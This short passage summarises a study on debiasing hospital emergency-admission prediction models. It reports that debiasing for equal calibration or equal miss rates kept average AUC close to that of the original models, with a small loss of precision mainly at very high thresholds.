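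Debiasing can reduce performance only slightly when the goal is not parity of predictions. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* debiased models for equal calibration or equal miss rates in two hospital datasets, and their average AUC stayed within 0.01 of the original models'. In one dataset, equalising miss rates across combinations of attributes slightly reduced precision, but mainly at thresholds so high that the model would miss most admissions.
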